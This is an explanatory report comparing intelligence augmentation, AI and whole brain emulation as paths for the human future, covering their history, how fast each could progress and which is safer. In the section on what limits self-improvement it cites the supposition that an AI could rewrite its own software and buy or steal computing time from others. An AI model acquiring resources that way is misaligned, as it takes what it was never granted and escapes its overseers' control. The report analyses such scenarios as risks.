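# Intelligence augmentation, artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation as rival visions of the human future

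## Three views of how people and machines will develop

Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the use of technology to raise what a person can understand and solve. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly aimed instead to build machines that do the intellectual work alone. Whole brain emulation, a more distant proposal, would reproduce a particular brain inside a computer. Each is associated with a vision of the human future, and people have argued since the 1950s about which vision is likely and which is worth working towards.

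Shan Carter, an interface designer, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, described three views in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an article in the online machine learning journal *Distill*. In the machines-only view, which is common, computers keep getting better at solving problems while people stay largely unchanged. In the modified-brain view, people change at the hardware level, either directly through neural interfaces or indirectly through emulation. Carter and Nielsen argued for a new-tools view, in which AI helps people invent cognitive technologies. These are representations and operations that people learn and then think with, such as writing, algebra or maps.

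They gave the two rival views a sentence each and did not compare the dangers, so the fuller versions have to come from elsewhere.

On the machines-only view, machines end up doing the thinking that matters. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a history of AI and human-computer interaction (HCI), collects several early statements of this view. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years and genius-level performance a few months later. Minsky's date was badly wrong, but the reasoning behind the forecast does not depend on it. Once machines do the research, the pace of progress depends on how much each gain in intelligence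 helps to produce the next (recursive improvement), and no longer on how fast people learn. The dangers are that the machines may have the wrong goals and that people may lose their say in what happens. Ross Quillian, another AI researcher in the *Life* article, thought people might have to choose sides, and sided with intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise".

In the modified-brain view, human minds or copies of them continue to do the thinking. Biology and medicine limit the pace of development, because people must operate on brains or scan them, then show that the result works. Some of the dangers are already visible on a small scale. Experts consulted for the US Government Accountability Office's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) warned that companies could obtain users' brain data without their understanding or consent, and that some trial participants had lost their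 implants because nobody paid for support after the trial ended. Emulation would add a danger that implants don't pose, because whoever runs the computer could copy, pause or delete the emulation, which might be a person.

If the new-tools view is right, people will go on thinking for themselves, but with different concepts. The pace of change will depend on how often someone finds a good new representation and how long everyone else takes to learn it. Even experts can be slow to learn one. Carter and Nielsen recalled that Richard Feynman mystified his fellow physicists when he presented his diagrams to them in 1948. The physicists acclaimed Julian Schwinger's method, which was mathematically equivalent, but Feynman's later proved more powerful. The danger is less dramatic than on the other views. People may come to depend on tools they do not understand, and may absorb a model's mistakes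 along with its insights.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

Most of this disagreement was in print by 1962. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) proposed building a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He observed that intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so waiting for a genius to sort out the economy was hopeless. He drew a comparison with physical power, which the Romans could have tried to increase by breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when James Watt tapped power outside the human body. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, while his muscles supply about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ten-thousand-to-one ratio would give its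 user an IQ of a million.

Ashby bases his argument on a definition of problem-solving as selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities. Generating the possibilities is easy, but rejecting the wrong ones is hard. He calculated that collisions between molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce a given short equation, coded in 73 binary symbols, over a hundred thousand times a second. But a small selection can set off a larger one. Someone who picks one of two plumbers he knows makes a selection of one bit, and his secretary, who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, makes one of 15.6 bits. A designer can therefore make the small selection, of a goal and a machine, and leave the large one to the machine. Ashby imagined coupling such a machine to a whole society, with targets such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes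 a week. The machine would keep forcing random changes until the targets held, then stop.

Ashby saw that this might take forever. A thousand components with a hundred possible settings each give 100^1000 combinations, more than any computer could search. But he argued that real problems can often be divided into parts that can be solved separately. If the machine can settle each component on its own, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He left open how far social problems can be divided this way. Either way, the person sets a goal and waits, and nobody's understanding grows. Although Ashby described his proposal as amplifying intelligence, it is closer to AI than to IA.

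J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people to stay involved in work done with computers. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) began from a 1957 study of his own working hours, in which he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate. Based on the study, he proposed a division of labour in which people set goals, frame hypotheses, judge results and deal with very improbable events, while computers turn the hypotheses into testable models, run simulations and plot graphs. He also wanted computers to help formulate problems as well as solve them. The computers of 1960 could not help formulate problems because they were bound to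 programs written in advance.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" to avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history.

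Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for the Air Force. The report defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. Ashby's machine leaves out comprehension. Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system, which he called H-LAM/T (a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained). A change in any part can spread through the rest. His example was a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts with a stylus. Faster copying makes it practical to write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which lets the writer attempt more complicated arguments. To test the reverse, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing became slower, larger and more tiring. He asked what would have happened to record-keeping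 and careful argument if every pencil had been like that.

The brick example shows that tools affect how hard it is to write things down. It does not show that they change language and thought over generations, a larger hypothesis that Engelbart assumed for the sake of discussion. He adopted Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" with some hesitation and changed its meaning. He did not mean an attempt to raise native intelligence, and he attributed the amplified intelligence to the person and the tools together. Under his research plan, researchers should pursue the quickest gains first, beginning with tools for computer programmers, and use their added effectiveness to pursue later gains.

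Writers disagree about how far AI and IA were rivals. Carter and Nielsen wrote that the two had often competed for money and talented researchers. The interface designer Bret Victor, who read their draft, replied that he could not offhand think of examples (Victor (2017), in *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence*). Grudin gives some from HCI, an imperfect stand-in for IA because much HCI work concerned screen layouts and command names, a long way from Engelbart's ambitions. When early enthusiasm for AI faded around 1960, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for its large computers, and a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, used time on them to build Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. In the 1980s an AI-based research consortium turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold rise in productivity. Licklider, who became head of a Pentagon research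 office in 1962, also presided over the start of lavish funding for AI.

### Outsourcing and transformation

Carter and Nielsen restated the old dispute as a difference between two uses of a computer. Cognitive outsourcing means handing a mental task to a machine and getting back an answer, such as the best move in a Go position or tomorrow's temperature in Tokyo. Cognitive transformation is a lasting change in the concepts and operations a person thinks with. Descartes produced such a change in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry in algebra and algebra in geometry. Carter and Nielsen accepted that outsourcing matters but thought transformation was the deeper aim, and they presented a small tool for designing fonts as a sign that AI could support it.

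The tool works as follows. An image of a single letter, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web learned to rebuild such images from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. Every choice of the 40 gives a letter, and nearby choices generally give similar letters, so the network provides a kind of map of possible fonts. To find the direction of "bolder" on this map, the program takes the latent variables of several bold fonts and averages them, does the same for several fonts that are not bold, and subtracts:

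bolding vector = (average of the bold examples) − (average of the non-bold examples)

To embolden a new font, it adds a little of this vector to the font's 40 numbers and has the network draw the result. Adding more makes the letter bolder. (In this model, the lists of numbers must all keep the same geometric length, so the addition is slightly more complicated.) The same method works for other features. For example, a user who drags five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another gets a control for serifs.

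When Carter and Nielsen's tool makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar and thickens the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside. This preserves the hole in the letter, which a crude program would soon fill in by adding pixels all round the edges. Professional designers also protect the hole, because it keeps the letter legible, but nobody programmed that rule into the tool. Carter and Nielsen claimed that users can internalise such operations and begin to think with them, as practised Photoshop users think of applying the clone stamp to a layer.

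They acknowledged the defects. Many of the capital Qs lack a tail, and heavy bolding roughens the edges and erodes the serifs. One vector need not suit every font, and designers embolden serif and sans-serif letters differently. Similar models of faces have a worse fault. Adding a "smile" vector also makes a face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photographs were smiling.

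Victor raised a more basic objection. Carter and Nielsen had written that the tool makes the rule about enclosed space available to the user, and he asked whether it made available the rule or just the bolded font. He argued that a tool that augments intelligence has to leave its user with a better understanding of the subject, and that a model doesn't do this if it learns a principle without passing it on. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Alan Kay, for whom a bicycle amplifies what the body does while a car lets the muscles wither, and he suspected that the font tool was more like the car.

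Judging by the essay, Victor has the stronger argument. Carter and Nielsen presented a demonstration but no experiment on users, and their published version conceded that the principle is "merely implicit in the model" and that a better tool would make it explicit. The do-it-yourself control is the stronger case for transformation, because the user has to supply the concept by choosing examples with and without it. Even so, the judgment depends largely on what counts as internalising an operation. The thought "apply the clone stamp" is useless away from Photoshop. *Cognitive Artifacts*, an essay that quotes Carter and Nielsen, gives the abacus and Arabic numerals as examples of tools that people can internalise to strengthen their independent thinking. That standard is stricter and closer to Victor's.

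Carter and Nielsen also imagined a loop in which new cognitive technologies help people build better AI, which in turn helps people invent more cognitive technologies. The result would be runaway growth in the range of human thought, a "Singularity" in people rather than the one others had predicted in machines. The loop resembles Engelbart's plan, with AI added to the list of tools. Carter and Nielsen called it "at present extremely speculative" and said their own examples helped build AI at most indirectly.

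### Brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. GAO found no consensus on the term and defined it narrowly, as an electronic technology that lets a person control an external device with brain signals, which excludes devices that stimulate the brain. Such a system measures brain activity while the user imagines an action, decodes what the user intends, and sends the command to a cursor or a robotic arm. Some BCIs are worn as caps or headbands, while others are implants, which pick up stronger and more precise signals but usually require brain surgery. Because of that risk, trials of implants were limited to people with severe disabilities as of 2024. A research definition quoted by BNCI Horizon 2020, a European project on such interfaces, is broader and includes devices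 that enhance the nervous system's natural output as well as those that replace or restore it. The modified-brain view depends on devices that enhance, because one that restores lost speech does not let anyone do more than other people already can.

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its behaviour by reproducing its internal dynamics. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which matches outputs without reproducing their causes, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Building an emulation requires recordings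 of a brain at work, a map of its neurons and the synapses that join them (a connectome), and a model that fits the two together. Nobody knows how detailed the model has to be. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may also need to include hormones, the brain's supporting cells, or individual molecules.

Emulation is hard to place among rival visions of the future. Carter and Nielsen count it as a way of changing human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), places it beside AI as a route to machine superintelligence, and treats brain implants as a separate route. Both classifications are reasonable, because an emulation would get its memories and character from a person but run on a computer, where engineers could speed it up, copy it or alter it. The usual way of mapping synapses also destroys the brain, so the original would not live on as an improved human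 being. Whether the person survives as the copy is a question about personal identity that scanning cannot settle, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave it aside. The classification matters because those who think of emulations as people will see them as a way for humanity to keep up with machines, while those who think of them as machines will worry about controlling them. This report follows Carter and Nielsen in placing emulation under the modified-brain view, but any argument about fast, copyable digital minds applies to emulations too.

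### Mixed futures, forecasts and recommendations

The views are compatible. AI already speeds up work on modified brains. GAO reported that it shortens the calibration a BCI needs for each new user. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it has also helped to cut the cost of tracing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The views can also come true one after another, as Licklider expected, or hold for different people at the same time, if most users outsource their thinking while a few scientists and artists learn to think in new ways.

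Each view combines a forecast with a recommendation about what to work for, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Good, for example, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he also held that human survival depended on building one early. The forecast failed, but that does not make the recommendation stronger or weaker. Licklider kept the two separate, predicting that machines would surpass people but still recommending a partnership between them.

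Carter and Nielsen similarly allowed that machines may in the end exceed people at all or most cognitive tasks, but they argued that personal growth has a value of its own, and that people enjoy learning to play chess or Go well even though machines play better. That defence protects the recommendation from almost any result in AI research. It also makes the new-tools view more modest, because a future in which people study for pleasure while machines make the discoveries would satisfy that view. Victor attacked the recommendation by supposing that the programme succeeds, and that models find the deep principles and display them for people to absorb. He asked what would then be left for IA to do, and whether people who had lost the ability to find such principles themselves would be living in a civilisation anyone wanted.

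## Arguments about how fast each path could go

Each of the three views involves a feedback loop. Machines could design better machines, enhanced people could devise better enhancements, and people with new ways of thinking could invent more of them. Disagreements about speed are mostly about how long each cycle takes, how much improvement it adds, and what delays it.

### Editing software and editing brains

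The idea of a loop in which machines design better machines comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because this includes designing machines, he called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected computers to signal perhaps a million times faster than the brain, though he thought an ultraintelligent machine would also have to do many things in parallel. He thought people would probably model the first one on themselves, using artificial neural circuitry. Machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

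Besides faster signalling, the case for AI advancing more quickly rests on how easily software can be tested and changed. A programmer can copy a program, change one line, run both versions on the same thousand problems and keep the better one, all in an afternoon. Every copy can have the improvement by evening. Large AI models are slower to change, because training one can take months, but the finished model can still be copied in minutes. A surgeon who alters a brain with an implant can't test the change on an identical patient or restore an earlier version. The tissue has to heal, the patient has to learn to use the device, and doctors must watch for years in case some harm appears late. Each new patient also needs a separate operation.

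In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that farming, science and computers each made further discoveries easier, but nobody has ever rewritten the brain that makes the discoveries. An AI, he argued, could rewrite its own code from scratch. He compared upgrading a human being to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 is hard, he argued, but enlarging the bird is harder because the parts of a living thing work together only within narrow limits.

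He applied the comparison to an extreme proposal, in which researchers scan a person into a computer and make the copy superintelligent before anyone builds an AI. They would need more computing power than the brain has, because they would have to simulate all its messy biology. The scanning technology would already have given neuroscientists several years of very detailed pictures of neural circuits at work. To make the copy smarter, the researchers would also have to understand how the brain's main functions contribute to intelligence. With that computing power, data and understanding, they could probably have built an AI already.

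The argument concerns which technology comes first, and it is stronger against upgraded emulations than against methods that don't require anybody to understand intelligence. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay on ways to make people much cleverer, distinguishes emulation, which has to produce a working mind from nothing, from other methods, which start with a normal brain and modify it. Genetic methods, for instance, would use variants that correlate with intelligence, without anyone having to explain what the variants do. Yudkowsky was not very confident in his conclusion, and said that he might switch jobs if someone found a form of augmentation that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

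In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that building on human intelligence should be easier than first working out what people are and then building machines that match them. His reason was that nature has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. He treated intelligence amplification as a separate route to superhuman intelligence and included computer networks and better software for teams as well as implants. He estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks in any written intelligence test. He expected greater-than-human intelligence, by one route or another, between 2005 and 2030.

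Vinge was less encouraging about implants. A slow link into the brain might work even if the electrodes missed their exact targets, because people can learn to use it, and 100 bits a second would greatly help some stroke patients. Plugging into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be far harder. Vinge suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos, so that the brain could form around them. In people, testing such an enhancement would take about twenty years, because the subject has to grow up. His argument for a head start is therefore much stronger for external tools than for implants.

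### What limits each loop

A feedback loop can continue indefinitely and still produce very little. To distinguish such loops from those that produce exponential growth, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used a measure from nuclear physics, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, this number was 1.0006. Any value above 1 gives exponential growth, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They would have doubled every tenth of a second if all of them had appeared at once, but 0.6 per cent came late, from the decay of fission products. This small delayed fraction made the doubling about 1,200 times slower. The example shows that growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much it yields, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence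 about minds.

He then described three possible returns on using intelligence to improve intelligence. If returns are poor, the process fizzles. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that does an amount of work w on itself gains only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work give an improvement of 6.908 units. Reinvesting that raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Middling returns produce growth like that of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades. This growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson. High returns produce the explosion that Good described. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case came partly from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*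 as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But this evidence shows how hard the steps were for natural selection, and engineers may find different steps hard.

Small differences in difficulty separate these outcomes. The essay *Why AI may not foom* describes each improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the labour it requires. If each improvement makes an AI 10 per cent better at research, the first takes a month and the rest require the same labour, each arrives sooner than the last and the whole infinite series takes eleven months. If each needs 10 per cent more labour than the one before, they arrive monthly and growth is exponential. At 20 per cent more, each gap is about 9 per cent longer than the last and progress slows. The essay argues that later improvements will probably give less for the effort, because researchers will pick the easy and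 fruitful ones first. That seems right, but the outcome depends on how much less, which isn't known from theory.

An endless series in eleven months is impossible because computers have physical limits, which Yampolskiy (2015) analysed in a survey of self-improving software. Ordinary limits would slow progress much earlier, since new chips need factories and many ideas need experiments that have to wait for chemical reactions or human subjects. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could go a long way before it needed a factory, by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on other people's computers. Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to test whether a change is an improvement. It should go fastest in work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly where results take a long time to appear.

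Enhanced people could design better enhancements, but each round would require operating on adults or raising children. Neuroscientists with better brains would design a better implant, volunteers would receive it, and some of those volunteers would have to train as neuroscientists before the next round. Yudkowsky feared that regulators would refuse to approve the experiments, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their field. He also doubted that early gains would matter much, since raising an average person to an IQ of 140 produces nobody smarter than the people we already have. This goes too far, because many more researchers with an IQ of 140 would get more research done, though they would still need twenty years of education. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, added that much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development, which makes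 large gains difficult in adults, and that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect. Emulations would avoid most of these delays, since anyone with the necessary computers could copy them and run them fast.

New cognitive tools need no surgery, and once someone has invented a notation, anyone can learn to use it. But one good tool may not lead to another. In a published debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson observed that sets of tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but that these bursts usually end quickly. He devoted a chapter to Engelbart, whose research plan comes closest to a trial of a feedback loop in which better tools help people invent still better ones. AI may help produce more new representations, but it doesn't shorten the time a person needs to learn one. If AI comes to do most of the inventing, the loop for tools becomes the loop for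 machines, with the added step of people learning the results.

### A chip in the head and a chip in a data centre

Some people hope that implants will let human beings keep pace with machines by joining them. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson founded Kernel to build a brain chip on roughly this reasoning. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *No Third AI Way* that the hope is mostly false. If a chip can do a task as well as a human brain can, putting it in a worker's head rather than a distant data centre makes almost no difference to what it can do. In his view, the person adds value only if ordinary human brains are still more productive than artificial hardware at some important tasks.

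Hanson thought artificial hardware would beat the brain on cost. Factories can produce hardware very rapidly, and engineers can eventually make it run much faster on much less energy, while people grow slowly, think at a fixed speed, and are fragile and expensive. He accepted that artificial hardware was still very bad at the relevant tasks when he wrote, but AI has since improved at them, which weakens the opposing case.

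If anyone can make more machines for less than it costs to feed a worker, machines will not stay scarce. The remark about factories therefore answers an objection an economist might raise, that people can keep their jobs even if machines are better at everything, so long as machines are scarce and have more valuable things to do. One reader complained under the post that implants, emulations and AI were all in development and would interact, so it was a mistake to argue as if there could be only one. That is fair as a description of research, and people with implants may well exist alongside much AI. But Hanson was asking whether an implant would protect its owner's job, and the reader's complaint does not refute his answer.

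The argument would fail if a direct connection made the pair much better than a person with a screen, but Shulman thought this unlikely. An AI that was trying to help would understand people's speech perfectly well, so the delay would come almost entirely from how slowly they think rather than how slowly they communicate. He estimated that the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. After that, the AI would have improved while the brain stayed much the same, and the combination would be "basically AI systems".

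### An economy of copied minds

Hanson expected emulations to displace humans in most jobs and leave them living comfortably on the margins. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that engineers can scan a brain and run an emulation of it cheaply, then used standard economics to work out what would follow. In his scenario, employers train one emulated worker, or em, and copy it a million times. Most copies exist only to finish a short task and are then deleted. Once ems of a thousand people compete for jobs, wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware.

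In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today a firm can get more lathes within months, but a skilled lathe operator takes about twenty years to raise and train. Without that delay, output can double in roughly the time a factory needs to produce its own mass. He bases his estimate partly on this reasoning and partly on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Many ems think a thousand times faster than people, but Hanson considers it a myth that their speed explains the growth.

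In Hanson's scenario, an economy of brain emulations, or ems, grows very fast even if no mind in it is cleverer than the cleverest person alive. He assumed that brains would remain poorly understood, so nobody could usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. This growth doesn't depend on Good's loop, in which machines keep making themselves more intelligent, so doubting that loop is not enough to show that change will be slow.

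Two of Hanson's assumptions are doubtful. He assumed competitive, lightly regulated markets, partly because they are easier to analyze, and an economy that doubles in weeks also needs mines, power stations and transport to grow at the same rate. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations arrived. AI has advanced much too quickly since 2016 for that to be likely. The copied workers in such an economy would more probably be AI systems, but the reasoning about factories and wages is nearly the same for them.

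### Where people want a human being

Both of Hanson's arguments concern tasks where the customer cares only about the result. In other tasks, people also care who does the work, so it matters a good deal whether the thinking happens in a human brain or a data centre. For example, defendants may accept a prison sentence from a judge but refuse one from a program, even if the program makes fewer mistakes.

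Hanson made one exception in *No Third AI Way*, writing that people could reserve certain jobs for humans, however much better machines were at them, if global political coordination were strong enough. Vinge was more pessimistic and thought that banning an advance in automation merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a serious worry for weapons or exports, but less so for courts and parliaments. A country that insists on human judges for the sake of legitimacy does not lose its trials to a foreign competitor, so it can do this without a global agreement.

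Taste gives human artists less protection from machine competition than it seems to. Vinge proposed combining computer graphics with the aesthetic sense of human artists, assuming that machines would lack one. But if taste means knowing what an audience will like, a machine can learn it from what audiences choose. Artists are then safe only where buyers want something made by a person, as some buyers of pottery do. Carter and Nielsen write in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* that the benefit of storytelling often lies more in making the story and in the relationships formed along the way than in the finished product. That benefit is a good reason to keep telling stories, but it will support few paid jobs.

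Responsibility falls somewhere between the two. When a bridge collapses, people want to sue or punish someone, and a program has nothing to lose. But legislators could make the company that runs the program liable, and then no engineer would have to sign the drawings. An engineer who does sign may also come to approve designs she can't check. She would then keep the job and take the blame despite having had little influence on the bridge.

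Society could reserve many posts for human beings without giving anyone a reason to get a brain implant. A judge, for example, can read an AI's analysis of a case on a screen, and the judgment is legitimate because the judge made it. An implant would help only if it improved the judge's own thinking, and it might do harm if the losing side suspected that the implant had decided the case.

Humans would have fewer clear advantages over emulations, or ems. An em of a great designer would have the designer's taste, and an em could presumably fear punishment as the original did. Only legitimacy would clearly favour biological humans, and even that depends on whether the law treats ems as persons. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, as it surely would if a candidate could copy his supporters. He considers weighting votes by speed instead, which human voters would have good reason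 to reject.

### How much faster people would help

Tasks left to people can limit how much machines speed up a project. Suppose a project would take people 1,000 days on their own, and machines take over 90 per cent of the work and do it 100 times faster. The machines' part takes 9 days, but the people's part still takes 100. The total is 109 days, so the project goes only 9.2 times faster. If an implant, a drug or a better notation then made the people 1.5 times faster, their part would fall to 67 days and the total to 76. This would raise the overall speed-up by 44 per cent, to 13.2 times.

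Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If h is the human share of the original work, a is how much faster augmentation makes the people, and s is how much faster the machines are, then

speed-up = 1 / (h/a + (1 − h)/s)

With a at 1.5 and s at 100, the benefit of augmentation falls as the human share does:

| Human share of the work | Speed-up with ordinary people | Speed-up with people 1.5 times faster | Gain |
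|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 13.2 | 44% |
| 1% | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 94 | 3% |

The value of augmentation depends on how much of the remaining time is taken up by human work. If people do 10 per cent of the work, they account for 92 per cent of that time, and if they do 1 per cent, they account for about half. Progress in AI can therefore raise or lower the value of augmentation. If machines get faster at the tasks they already do, human work takes up a larger share of the time, and helping people is worth more. When people do 1 per cent of the work and machines are 1,000 times faster, the same help increases overall speed by a further 44 per cent. If machines take over more kinds of task, augmentation is worth less.

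Employers will usually find the second kind of progress more tempting. Cutting the human share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the project more than five times faster. Without handing over more work, the people would have to become about nine times faster to match that, and no one has proposed an enhancement of that size for adults. These figures illustrate Hanson's argument. Augmentation is valuable as long as something keeps people in the process, such as a law or a gap in what machines can do, but the delays people cause give employers a reason to remove them.

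The calculation treats the human share of the work as fixed, but if people check the machines' work, their share may grow as the machines produce more. It also assumes that people and machines take turns, though in practice they can often work at the same time, and it omits the price of an enhancement and the months spent learning to use it. Finally, it omits waiting time. If 5 per cent of the project is spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, which nobody can speed up, and people do 10 per cent, the speed-up is only 6.3. Augmentation raises it to 8.0, a gain of 27 per cent.

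The most serious omission is the quality of decisions. Shulman thinks enhancement will have to prove useful mainly by improving early decisions, because people cannot stay competitive with machines for long. Suppose one project in three fails because somebody chose the wrong problem. People with good enough judgement to avoid those failures would raise useful output by 50 per cent, whether they did a tenth of the work or a thousandth. They would lose that advantage too if machines became better at choosing problems.

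## Arguments about which path is safer

A slow path may still be worth taking first if it makes a later step less dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether people would handle AI designed from scratch better if brain emulations already existed. He thought such AI would eventually outperform anything modelled on a human brain, so people would have to face it at some point. The same question applies to enhanced people, implants and new cognitive tools.

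### Emulation before AI

*Superintelligence 27*, from the online reading group Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's book, summarised three reasons for thinking emulations safer than other AI, and Bostrom's doubts about each. The first is that emulations would be easier to predict, because we know a good deal about how people behave. But that knowledge would be less useful once engineers started altering the copies, and a careful designer can make an AI easy to understand. The second is that an emulation would inherit human values. But one accurate enough to do paid work might not be accurate enough to keep its original's conscience, and human beings often behave badly anyway. The third is that emulations might change the world more gradually, since at first they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. That would leave more time to respond, but it would also give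 rivals time to catch up, and Bostrom thought a world of several competing powers was a worse prospect.

Bostrom's main worry about whole brain emulation was that the research might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that this would probably happen before the research yielded even a crude, distorted copy of a person. Emulating a person requires an enormous amount of detail, while the builder of a neuromorphic AI may need only a few principles and can improvise the rest. Bostrom disliked the neuromorphic route because people could succeed at it without understanding what they had built. He preferred AI worked out from first principles, whose designers might be able to prove theorems about its behaviour.

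AI has not developed the way Bostrom preferred. Companies train today's large models on vast amounts of data and can prove very little about what the models will do. Bostrom also warned against methods that substitute computing power for insight, and today's models are closer to that than to a mathematical design. Neuromorphic AI may still be less safe than these models, but the difference is smaller than he hoped.

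If emulations came first, somebody would probably still build AI from scratch. Bostrom gave several reasons why this second transition might be safer than going straight to AI. A new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations than over ordinary people, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast, and might be cleverer than any human researcher. The group that first produced emulations could also use them to extend its lead, then work on AI without a rival close behind.

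Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, took a figure for that lead from the nuclear bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead would give them four thousand years to design safeguards. But only their thinking would speed up. If training and testing an experimental AI takes a month, they could run 48 experiments one after another in four years, however fast they think, and each would feel to them like an 83-year wait. Salamon saw an advantage in this, because computers would no longer seem to improve too fast to keep track of. The extra thinking time would help most if careful thought can solve the safety problem, and much less if progress depends on trial and error.

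Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk over both transitions was unclear. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubts that humans can learn on their own to control AI, and who worries little about neuromorphic AI or competing powers.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. The arrival of emulations carries 10 per cent, and the later move from emulations to AI carries 15 per cent, because the emulations help to manage it. Neuromorphic AI carries 40 per cent. All these figures are purely illustrative. If p is the chance that emulation research yields neuromorphic AI first, then

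total risk = 0.40p + (1 − p)(1 − 0.90 × 0.85)

The chance of getting safely through both transitions is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so the risk is 23.5 per cent if the research never goes astray. The risk rises with p, and emulation first is safer than direct AI only while p is below about 0.39.

| Chance that neuromorphic AI comes first (p) | Total risk | Compared with direct AI (30%) |
|---|---|---|
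| 0 | 23.5% | 6.5 points safer |
| 0.2 | 26.8% | 3.2 points safer |
| 0.39 | 29.9% | about equal |
| 0.6 | 33.4% | 3.4 points more dangerous |
| 0.8 | 36.7% | 6.7 points more dangerous |

Bostrom thought the spill-over probable, which puts p above one half and makes direct AI the safer choice on these figures. The comparison also depends on how much emulations would help later. If they were no better than people at managing AI, the second transition would carry the full 30 per cent risk, and the total risk would be 37 per cent even if p were zero. Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI from 30 per cent to below about 22 per cent for developing them first to be safer.

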